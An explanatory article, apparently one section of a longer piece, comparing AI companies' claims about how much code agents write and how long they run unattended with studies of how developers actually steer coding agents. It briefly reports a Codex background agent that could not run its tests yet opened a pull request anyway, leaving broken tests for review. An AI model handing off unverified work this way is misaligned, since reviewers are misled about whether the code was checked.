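# Company claims about coding agent autonomy compared with studies of how developers use agents

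## How a coding agent works and where a person can step in

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands, and repeats these steps until it judges a software task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. AI companies report that such systems now write most of their code. Researchers who watch professional developers at work describe what sounds like much more cautious use. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) followed 13 experienced developers, and the median developer had the agent carry out 1.8 steps per prompt (the message a person types to the agent). Both accounts can be true, because a developer can give an agent sixty small instructions in a day and check each result without typing a line of code.

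### The loop

A language model by itself can only return text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that gives it tools for searching, editing and running commands, and feeds each tool's result back to it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop with three phases, in which the agent gathers context, acts and verifies the result, then repeats. Given the single instruction to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each action only after seeing the result of the previous one.

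A turn runs from a person's message to the point where the agent next stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times turns this way, ending each one when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A session is a connected series of turns in one agent conversation or process. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the person may watch, redirect the agent or step away during a turn. Much of the disagreement about autonomy is over which of these three things people do.

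### One login page, from request to merge

Suppose a developer wants a login page for a small web application. She opens Claude Code in a terminal and types, "Add a login page that checks an email address and a password against the existing user table." She could stop there or write three pages of requirements. Researchers measure such prompts by the number of steps, or distinct instructions for the agent to carry out. Huang and colleagues counted steps by hand, including to-do items, imperative verbs and questions. Her prompt has one step by this count, however many files the agent opens to carry it out. They separately counted the steps the agent executed, because an interruption or an earlier plan can make that number differ from the number in the prompt.

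Claude Code saves her message and every tool call and result that follows in a plain-text file on her computer. Her employer may also turn on a usage log. According to Anthropic's reference, that log has an entry for each prompt, with the prompt's length and the turn's duration. The log hides the prompt's text unless someone changes the setting.

The agent may start with a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, it reads files and proposes changes, but normally doesn't edit the source code until the developer approves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, developers can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and explain what should change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Huang and colleagues watched one developer who was building a login system for a data-labelling platform. This developer had a 70-step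 plan but never let the agent execute more than six steps at once, and so was among the boldest delegators in the study by plan length but close to the middle by steps per prompt.

Once she approves the plan, the agent creates the page and changes the server code. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so she can rewind if the result is wrong, but rewinding can't undo actions on remote systems such as a live database. If she has chosen to approve actions one by one, the agent also stops before each edit or shell command and waits for her to approve or reject it. The usage log records this wait separately from the command's running time, but both count toward the turn's wall time, which is the elapsed clock time including any waiting. If she goes to lunch while a permission request is pending, the turn's wall time includes her time away.

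The developer can also interrupt the agent, which means stopping or redirecting it while it is working, without waiting to be asked. She can press the escape key to cancel the running action at once, or type a correction and let the agent carry on. Claude Code holds the message until the current tool calls finish, and the agent then reads it within the same turn. A record of turn durations can therefore show one unbroken turn even though a person intervened partway through. Steering is the broader term for anything a person does to direct the work, whether planning, instructing, watching, correcting or reviewing.

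The agent then runs the tests, reads any failures, edits the code and runs the tests again, and the transcript records each step. The developer may prefer to open the page in a browser and try to log in, but the transcript won't include this check unless she reports what she saw. It also won't show how much she read of the diff, the display of the lines that differ between the old and new versions of the code, unless she mentions it. The code's history doesn't record this either, so researchers have to ask developers or watch them to find out.

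When she is satisfied, she or the agent makes a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history under an author's name. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that its background agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who gave the task as co-author, and link to the full session log. Claude Code, by contrast, can add a co-author line to a commit, which the user can change or remove. A count of AI-written code based on the author field or co-author lines could therefore miss a login page that the agent wrote entirely.

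The changes usually sit on a branch, a separate copy of the project's line of development. To merge them into the main codebase, the developer opens a pull request, which submits them for review. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what a pull request includes, such as the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, the diff, and a box showing what still blocks merging. Reviewers can comment on single lines, and the developer or the agent can respond with further commits. Pull requests leave a much better record than the developer's terminal sessions, which is one reason researchers rely on them so heavily.

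Merging brings the proposed changes into the main codebase. According to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, anyone with push access, meaning permission to write to the project, can merge a pull request. They can also set it to merge automatically once the project's requirements are met, so how much human review a merge implies depends on those requirements. For pull requests from Copilot's cloud agent, Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that the person who requested the work cannot approve it, so if the project requires an approval, someone else has to give it. Merging can also obscure who did the work, because one option squashes all the commits in a pull request into one. Anyone who later counts commits on the main branch will then see a single commit where the developer and the agent may each have made several.

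### What auto-approve covers

Auto-approve settings let the agent act without asking permission for each action, and they differ in how much they allow. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the agent change files in the working folder and run a few common file commands, but the agent still asks about other commands. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the person's place and blocks those it rates as risky. Bypass mode skips nearly all checks.

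The meaning of auto-approval has also changed since some of the studies were done. When Anthropic published its autonomy measurements in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so an auto-approved session reflected the user's choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, and later versions extended this to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A high rate of auto-approval in logs from late 2026 may therefore reflect little more than users keeping the default setting.

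In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the person after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. But auto mode also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which should lengthen turns even if neither the model nor the task has changed.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard Codex preset in which the agent edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files outside it or to reach the network. A developer using this preset and an equally careful one using Claude Code's manual mode could answer very different numbers of permission requests while building the same login page.

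### Interactive agents, background agents and long runs

So far the developer has used the agent interactively. She could instead give the whole task to a background agent, which works in its own computing environment and typically returns a pull request. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that researches the project, makes a plan, changes code on a branch and optionally opens the pull request. GitHub argues that when developers use an assistant in the editor, decisions made during a session are lost unless someone commits them. This is partly a sales argument, since Claude Code, for one, keeps its transcript on the developer's machine, though her colleagues would not normally see that file.

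*Autonomous coding agents* (2025), a Thoughtworks technologist's account, describes one such background task from start to finish. Codex was asked to make category labels on a dashboard readable, so that "client-research" would appear as "Client Research". It read the project's instructions, searched the code by keyword, found an existing function that almost did the job, extended it and added a test. It then tried to run the tests but couldn't, because its environment was offline and not properly set up. It opened the pull request anyway, and two existing tests turned out to be broken, though the fix was trivial. Agents have improved a great deal since June 2025, but the episode still shows the effect of working without a person present. A developer at the keyboard could have repaired the environment partway through the task, whereas here the problem surfaced at review.

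Users can still step in while an agent works in the background. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* explains how to follow the session log and redirect Copilot as it works. After the agent has asked for review, a comment on the pull request can restart it, and GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) describes this follow-up as a new session. But Claude Code keeps the same session when a user reopens a conversation the next day, so the number of sessions per task is a poor measure for comparing products.

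A run is a long period of agent work that someone presents as unattended. It may consist of one turn or many restarted ones. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains how restarting works. The user sets a goal, such as a performance score of at least 90 for a web page, and a limit, such as five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, sends the agent back to work. Other loops repeat a prompt on a timer, for example to check every five minutes for reviewers' comments on a pull request. A timed loop left on over a weekend has a wall time of two days, though the agent may have been idle for most of it. Copilot's cloud agent has a hard limit of 59 minutes per session, so a longer run must span several sessions.

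People also run several agents at once. Microsoft's *Agent sessions and where agents run* suggests running separate sessions for debugging, reworking tests and documentation at the same time. Three agents working in parallel for an hour do three hours of agent work in one hour of elapsed time.

### Typical turns and extreme turns

Reports on how long agents work tend to give either the median or a very high percentile, and the two can be so far apart that they seem to describe different products. If 1,000 turns are sorted from shortest to longest, the median is the length in the middle, and the 99.9th percentile is the length that at most one turn exceeds.

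If 900 of 1,000 turns last one minute, 98 last ten minutes and two last an hour, the median is one minute, the average is two minutes and the 99.9th percentile is 60 minutes. If the two longest turns then grow to two hours each, the 99.9th percentile doubles, the average rises to about 2.1 minutes and the median stays the same. It would be true both that the longest stretches of autonomous work had doubled in length and that the typical turn was as short as before.

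### What companies and researchers measure

Six kinds of measure draw on the work described above:

- Authorship measures give the AI share of code, which is code attributed to AI divided by all the code counted.
- Duration measures give the length of a turn or a run, usually in wall time.
- Delegation measures ask how much work people hand over with little or no steering between the request and the result.
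- Logged behaviour comes from product logs, the usage records that a tool or its maker collects automatically, and covers turns, approvals and interruptions.
- Observed behaviour is what researchers see and count while developers work in front of them.
- Review measures ask who reads or approves the code before it is merged.

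## The share of code written by AI

Companies usually announce the AI share of code as a percentage, without saying how much code they attributed to AI or how much they counted in total. A figure such as 75% could be a share of characters, lines or pull requests, and it could cover code that a developer accepted in an editor or code that reached the main codebase. The choice of counting rule can more than double the percentage, as it did in two figures from Google for the same four weeks.

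### One month at Google, two answers

Google's engineers use an internal code editor with AI completion, which suggests anything from a few words to several lines at the cursor. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) calculates the share of code written by AI with this tool as the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. The calculation excludes pasted text. In June 2024 the share was 50%.

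The share of code attributed to AI depends on whether the total includes pasted text. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over four weeks of March 2025, AI completion accounted for 70.6% of characters when the total excluded pasted text and 28.7% when it included pasted text other than whole files and very long pastes. These percentages imply that of every 100 characters in the larger count, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

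Both versions are defensible. Leaving pastes out makes sense for measuring how much typing AI has replaced, since nobody typed them before either. A measure of where new code comes from would include them, but interpreting it requires knowing what the engineers pasted. If an engineer copies a function from a chatbot's reply, the formula counts it against the AI share even though AI wrote it.

The share also depends on how quickly the editor shows suggestions. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that reusing earlier suggestions, so that more appeared in time to be useful, raised AI's share of characters by 41% in relative terms. Engineers planned and checked their code the same way as before.

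### How the counting rule changes the answer

Suppose a small company has 46,000 lines of older code that people wrote by hand. Over one month its developers work with a coding agent and merge ten pull requests containing 40 commits. The month's lines fall into these groups:

- The agent wrote 2,400 lines that the developers merged unchanged.
- The agent wrote another 600 lines that the developers rewrote heavily before merging.
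- The developers typed 1,000 merged lines themselves.
- Build tools generated 1,000 merged lines automatically.
- The agent wrote 600 lines that the developers accepted at first but deleted before merging.
- The agent wrote 3,000 lines of scripts that the developers ran once and never merged.

Nine of the ten pull requests contain at least one line from the agent. Only 12 of the commits list it as a co-author, because some developers have turned off the co-author setting.

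| Counting rule | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, with only unchanged agent lines credited to AI | 2,400 / 4,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines, with rewritten agent lines also credited to AI | 3,000 / 4,000 | 75% |
| Merged lines, with automatically generated lines in the denominator | 2,400 / 5,000 | 48% |
| Merged lines plus throwaway scripts | 5,400 / 7,000 | 77% |
| Lines accepted or typed in the editor | 3,600 / 4,600 | 78% |
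| Pull requests with at least one agent line | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Commits that name the agent as co-author | 12 / 40 | 30% |
| All code in the codebase, old and new | 2,400 / 50,000 | 5% |

Lines are the most common unit, though a line with a short variable name counts as much as one with a dense calculation. If the agent's unchanged lines average 40 characters and the other merged lines average 30, the 60% in the table becomes 67% when measured in characters. Counting pull requests gives the highest figure because a single line from the agent is enough for the whole request to count as AI-written.

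The measured share of code written by AI depends on when the code is counted, because developers accept only some of what agents propose and merge only some of what they accept. A count taken in the editor includes the 600 lines that the company's developers deleted a day later.

The share depends most on whether the count covers new code or the whole codebase. Even if the agent wrote every new line for the following six months, it would have written only a little over a third of this company's code. That is why nearly all recent announcements refer to new code.

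Throwaway scripts used to matter little because people rarely spent an afternoon writing something they would run once, but an agent can write one in a minute. A company that included these scripts and credited the agent with the rewritten lines could report 86% for the month above, while a stricter count of the same month could give 48%.

### Claude Code's attribution rule

Measuring the share of code written by AI also requires a rule for deciding which lines came from AI. Anthropic offers business customers a dashboard that estimates how much of their merged code Claude Code wrote, and it documents its rule in unusual detail. When a developer merges a pull request on GitHub, the system extracts the added lines. It then finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it, and compares the added lines with what Claude Code wrote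 in those sessions. Before comparing, it trims spaces, standardises quotation marks and converts the text to lower case, so that simple reformatting doesn't prevent a match.

The count includes only "effective lines", which have more than three characters after this tidying. This excludes blank lines and lone brackets. The count also leaves out lock files (automatically written lists of the other software a project depends on), build output, saved test data and lines of more than 1,000 characters. If developers have changed the agent's code by more than 20%, it doesn't count as written by Claude Code.

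If the agent writes half of the login page that the developer in the previous section asked for, and she then leaves the branch alone for a month before finishing and merging it, that first half falls outside the 21-day window and counts as hers. Agent code that she heavily restructures also counts as hers. The dashboard would also miss any code she copied from a chat window or generated with a rival company's agent. Anthropic calls the figures a deliberate underestimate, which seems fair for lines of code, though a short standard line that she and the agent both happened to write could match by accident.

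The same dashboard uses a much looser standard for pull requests. It counts a pull request as written with Claude Code if at least one line matches, even if people typed the other thousand. A customer could therefore accurately quote a high percentage of pull requests and a modest percentage of lines.

This calculation does not include the prompt. Claude Code would still get credit for all the lines if the developer had dictated every condition that the login page should check. The developer would get credit for a test she typed herself, even if the agent had explained in detail how to write it.

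### Google's 25%, 50% and 75%

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the first widely reported company figure on an earnings call in October 2024, when he said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google (Fortune, 2024). Google's statement added that the code was "reviewed and accepted by engineers". The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* emphasized this phrase more than the percentage, because it implied that humans reviewed all AI code before it reached users.

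Pichai raised the figure to over 30% in April 2025, and by that autumn it was 50%. On April 22, 2026, he announced that 75% of all new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", according to Kanchwala's (2026) report from the company's Cloud Next conference, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*.

Google has not explained how it calculated these figures. Goldman (2025) reports in *The new CEO flex*, a July Fortune article, that spokespeople at Google, Microsoft and Salesforce declined to give details of how their companies arrived at such numbers. It was not even clear whether Google meant code that AI had suggested, that engineers had committed or that had gone into production.

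In the completion data, the AI share for March 2025 was 28.7% when pasted text counted toward the total, close to the 30% Pichai gave a month later. Without pasted text, the share was more than twice as high. The early announcements therefore probably used something like the formula that counts pasted text. That formula can't easily have produced 75% in 2026, because pasted text made up more than half of the characters a year before. Engineers may paste much less now that agents edit files directly. Google may also have changed the formula when the work changed.

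The rise from 25% to 75% spans a change in how Google's engineers use AI. In 2024 the AI mostly completed code at the cursor. By April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), Pichai was describing engineers who supervise teams of autonomous agents. The rise may also have been uneven, even though the three published figures are evenly spaced. *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75%* (2026), from the gaming site Tech4Gamers, reports that Google's finance chief was still giving a figure of about 50% on February 4. If so, either the share grew by half in eleven weeks or the February figure was out of date.

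The words "approved by engineers" describe Google's normal process, in which engineers submit each change to the codebase after code review, whether a person or a model wrote it. The phrase doesn't show how carefully anyone reads the AI-written code during that review.

### OpenAI and other companies

In OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject, chief executive Sam Altman said at the company's developer conference in October 2025 that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users", as quoted in techyes' *Sam altman almost all new code written at openai today*. The statement covers code from anyone who uses Codex, including an engineer who asks it one question a week and types everything else, so it doesn't show what share Codex itself wrote.

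In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). He also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, so the 80% sounds more like an informed impression than a measurement.

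Other companies have used different units. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories and some projects, a figure now mainly of historical interest. TechSpot collected later claims from other companies. Snap said AI accounted for more than 65% of its new code, and the financial company Chime said AI-assisted work rose in four months from 29% to 84% of the code it shipped. Such a fast increase could reflect rapid adoption of agents or a broad definition of "AI-assisted". Under some definitions, most of a developer's work counts as AI-assisted once she installs the tool and accepts a few lines.

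Some employers have set targets for the share of code written by AI. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Meta's internal documents set a goal for some teams in the first half of 2026 of having 65% of engineers use AI to write more than 75% of their committed code. Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. An engineer with such a target has a reason to ask an agent for a one-word fix she could have typed faster, which raises the share without changing what she gets done.

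### Anthropic and the 90% prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research checked the prediction a little over seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, charitably interpreting it as a claim about Anthropic alone. Amodei had already said in September that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and had told Salesforce's Marc Benioff in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many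 teams but not uniformly. News reports mostly repeated the stronger statement.

Redwood Research concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams at Anthropic, and that the company average was more like 50%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone ran once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The estimate is an informed guess based on Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, rather than a count of lines.

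Redwood also had to decide which code to count at an AI company. It excluded the code that models write during training, when they attempt practice problems and a program scores the results. Models write so much of this code that including it would push the AI share toward 100% regardless of what the engineers were doing. Redwood counted the kind of work that employees do or might otherwise have done. It also counted extra work that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a web page for browsing the results of an experiment.

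Anthropic's figures became more specific during 2026. On January 29, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* said that "70–90% of code is now being written with Claude Code assistance" across the company's teams. Code written with Claude's assistance is a looser standard than code written by Claude, and the figure is a range across teams, not a company average. In May, finance chief Krishna Rao said on a podcast that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the company's code, according to TechSpot.

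In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article on how far AI has taken over the company's research and engineering, gave the most precise figure. It put Claude's share at more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had been quoting 90% or more because their estimates included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Redwood had drawn much the same distinction the previous autumn.

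Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work. The lines not credited to Claude also include automatically generated code that no person typed. The dashboard Anthropic sells excludes many generated files, so its rule would probably give the company a higher share than the internal count does. In October 2026 Anthropic filed documents for its share offering, and LeMagIT's headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), gave the figure as 90% of "Claude's code", which may be narrower than all the company's code.

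Anthropic seems to be reaching the milestone later than Amodei predicted, and everyone else seems further from it. In May 2026, fourteen months after his prediction, Anthropic's published share of merged lines was still "more than 80%", although the true share could already have passed 90% given the gaps in attribution. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of the milestone would take nine to fifteen months, and the published figure is compatible with that.

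Individual engineers can have a higher share than any company average. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says AI writes 100% of his code, and one employee quoted by Anthropic had not personally written any code for about five months. These examples show what is possible for an experienced user at the company that makes the tool, and they are consistent with an average of 80%.

### Surveys and counts of public code

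Surveys reach developers outside the AI companies, but they rely on people's estimates of their own work. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that 979 of them estimated, on average, that 42% of the code they had committed or contributed in 2025 was AI-generated or significantly assisted by AI. They expected the share to be 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

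All of Sonar's respondents had used AI at work in the previous year, and including developers who hadn't would have lowered the average. The phrase "significantly assisted" raises the average, because it includes code that a person typed with AI's help. However, averaging individual answers will understate AI's share of the total if heavy users of AI also merge the most code. For example, if one developer merges 1,000 lines with a 90% AI share and another merges 200 with a 10% share, their average answer is 50%, but AI wrote 77% of the lines.

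In a survey for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 technology decision-makers in the United States estimated that AI generated or significantly refactored (restructured without changing what it does) between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. The respondents were managers at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering, and they may know less about who wrote a given line than the people who merged it. EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging the two surveys with Google's figure to get a number for the industry. The surveys do suggest that in 2025 the AI share was already substantial in ordinary companies, but probably well below the shares that AI companies were quoting a few months later.

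Anyone can inspect public code on GitHub, so it may offer an alternative to self-reports. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, a page from a little-known tracker of coding agents, attributed 5.1 million public contributions to Codex as of June 9, 2026. Amplifying treats its figures as a minimum, because an agent's work is visible only when a bot account or a label identifies it, and warns that estimates based on labels can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements.

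This figure is also only the numerator. To calculate a share, someone would need to count all public contributions over the same period and estimate how many of the unlabelled ones agents wrote. The total is growing very fast. Anthropic notes that GitHub handled about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Many of the additional commits presumably come from agents, and an unknown number of those carry no sign of it.

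### Eight times as much code per engineer

Anthropic's engineers could still be typing as much code as they used to, even with Claude's share above 80%, because the total has grown so much. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800. Claude would account for more than 640 of them, leaving up to 160 from other sources, which is more than the original 100. Some of those 160 will be generated code or Claude's work that the attribution system missed.

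Some of the code written by AI is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes raised the AI share of code without replacing any work that the engineer would realistically have done by hand.

The eightfold figure is relative to 2021–2025 in the article's introduction but to 2024 in its main text. The size of the increase also depends on the unit. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day, while its chart of merged lines showed the last quarter of 2025 at about 2.5 times the earlier level. If those figures cover roughly the same period and baseline, the average pull request had grown by about half.

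Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that eight times as many lines is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, it polled 130 employees on its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. The company expects the real gain was somewhat lower.

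Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code would imply for research. He wanted to estimate researcher uplift, which is 2 if AI helps as much as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. His simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, thinking and planning experiments:

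research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If the amount of code increases by a factor M and other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, so with M = 8 the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work. If the two are strong complements, like left and right shoes, extra code is of little use without extra thinking. If they are close substitutes, researchers can usefully spend nearly all their time producing code. Kwa therefore varied the elasticity of substitution, which is low for complements and high for substitutes, and asked what would have to be true for code output to have risen eightfold.

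| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity. In the top row, AI makes coding so fast that researchers spend little time on it and have more time for other work. In the bottom row, coding is only about four times faster, but researchers do almost nothing else. The uplift is nearly constant partly because the rise happens to be eightfold. For elasticities near 1, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the factor of the rise, and this is zero when M is about 7.4. The uplift would depend much more on the elasticity if the rise were threefold or fiftyfold.

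Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than the code that matters most.

The most questionable assumption in all of these models is that a new line of code is equivalent to an old one. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten experienced developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the middle of that range, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times and the uplift falls to roughly 2. Agents also lead people to produce things of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and completely redoing a project's statistics for one sanity check.

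Kwa still thinks the uplift was probably above 2 and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. He argues that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the earlier level, so the later rise to eight times can't be mostly due to wordiness. This argument answers the objection about wordiness well, but it is weaker against the objection about low-value code, because people will request more code on a whim as it becomes easier to produce. His METR colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be of very low value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6.

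Research progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so even an uplift of 2.8 would not make Anthropic's research move 2.8 times as fast. In April 2026 the company estimated that AI had sped up its overall pace by well under a factor of two. Kwa shows that this can be consistent with an uplift of 2.8. Under one estimate of how much labour and computing power each contribute, researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make the whole effort about 1.8 times as fast.

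Redwood Research had been more sceptical in 2025, guessing that even a 90% AI share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Kwa started from the growth in output, which is a better guide to productivity because a team's AI share could rise from 50% to 90% whether it merged as many lines as before or eight times as many.

### Authorship without autonomy

The AI share is also a poor measure of how independently the AI worked. In March 2025, AI supplied 70.6% of the characters that Google's engineers either typed or accepted from code completion, but the average accepted suggestion was only 62 characters long. Engineers chose where to put the cursor and saw each suggestion on the screen before accepting it.

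A high share of AI-written code can come with very different amounts of human involvement. An agent that wrote a login page overnight with nobody watching would produce a high share. So would the developer in Huang and colleagues' study who fed a long plan to the agent a few steps at a time, if that developer typed none of the code. A reliable count of merged lines can show that a model produced most of the text, but researchers need records of the work itself to find out who chose the design, who stepped in while the agent was working and who read the result before merging it.

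## Coding runs that last for hours or days

AI companies also point to long unattended runs as evidence that their agents can work alone. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the longest announced run increased from seven hours to a week. A long run is better evidence of independence than a high share of AI-written code, because people can't direct an agent while they sleep. However, the announcements usually give the length of the run but few details about the task, the preparation or the result. Run lengths are also easy to confuse with the time horizons published by METR, an evaluation organisation. Time horizons are also reported in hours, but they measure how long a task would take a skilled person.

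### The announced runs

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that a customer, the Japanese technology company Rakuten, had tested the model on a demanding refactor of open-source code that ran independently for seven hours. Rakuten's general manager of AI, Yusuke Kaji, said the run lasted "nearly seven hours" and amazed his team, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Their reaction suggests that this was presumably one exceptional run. Anthropic didn't name the project or describe the finished code in its announcement.

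Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* said in a single sentence that the company had seen the model stay focused "for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Journalists got more detail. Field (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, wrote that the model spent 30 hours building a chat application similar to Slack, produced about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it had finished. Fortune (2025) described the oversight as "minimal", which implies there was some.

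Eleven thousand lines in 30 hours is about six lines a minute, and a language model can write six lines in seconds. Most of the time must have gone into something else, such as testing, rewriting earlier code or waiting for commands to finish. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement also credited the model with "30+ hours of autonomous coding", but did not say how often this happened.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that in the company's own testing, GPT-5-Codex worked independently for more than seven hours at a time on large tasks, fixing failed tests and finishing successfully. The wording implies more than one such run, but OpenAI did not say how many there were or identify the tasks.

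The same announcement includes data on ordinary use by OpenAI employees, with their turns sorted by how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model generated. In the lowest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than the general-purpose GPT-5 model. In the highest tenth, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. A seven-hour run therefore does not show how long the model worked on a typical request.

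In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* raised the figure to more than 24 hours, which the company had observed in internal evaluations. The announcement included a video of the model refactoring Codex's own open-source code, but OpenAI had trimmed and sped up the video and didn't present it as the 24-hour run. The Decoder noted that OpenAI shared no details of the tasks that took so long.

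By the second half of 2026, OpenAI was describing its agents' work by the estimated time a person would need to do it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system itself might finish such a task in an afternoon.

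### How people keep an agent working

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The files the agent reads and the test results it receives use up this space, and a long run would fill it many times over. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle this through compaction. When a session nears the limit, the model shortens its history, keeps what seems most important and continues in a fresh context window. It repeats this until it finishes the task, which can involve millions of tokens. The shortened history may omit something that matters later, such as why the agent abandoned an approach six hours earlier.

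Notes saved in files can help a coding agent continue its work over a long run. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 became skilled at keeping notes for itself when developers gave it access to files. Anthropic's example was a "Navigation Guide" that the model wrote while playing Pokémon. A coding agent can record what it has finished, what it has tried and what comes next, then reread the file after compaction or at the start of a new session.

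The agent also needs a way to know when it has finished. The login page the developer requested in the earlier example might take an agent a few minutes. If she instead asked it to move all 300 pages of an old application to a new login system, and to continue until no page used the old system and every test passed, the work could take all night. No page is harder than the first, but the agent can always find its next task in the written specification and run the tests to check whether its last change worked. Without them, it would have to judge for itself whether the work was complete, and could easily stop at page 40.

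If the agent stops anyway, software can restart it. With the goal feature described earlier, a second model checks the result and sends the agent back to work, so one run can contain many attempts. In *Is this a world record?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-5.5 had worked for 19 hours on a project of about 1.4 million lines, and eventually for almost 24 hours. The user had set up a coordination file, a map of the project, automated checks and regular commits. Another participant pointed out that the run consisted of many turns and said it would have been more impressive as a single turn.

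Several agents can also divide the work. A lead agent assigns pieces to subagents, which return their results without filling the lead's context window with everything they read. Anthropic released tools for coordinating subagents alongside Sonnet 4.5, as well as a memory tool and a feature for editing the context. Its 30-hour claim may therefore reflect improvements in the surrounding software as well as in the model.

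### A 42-hour migration

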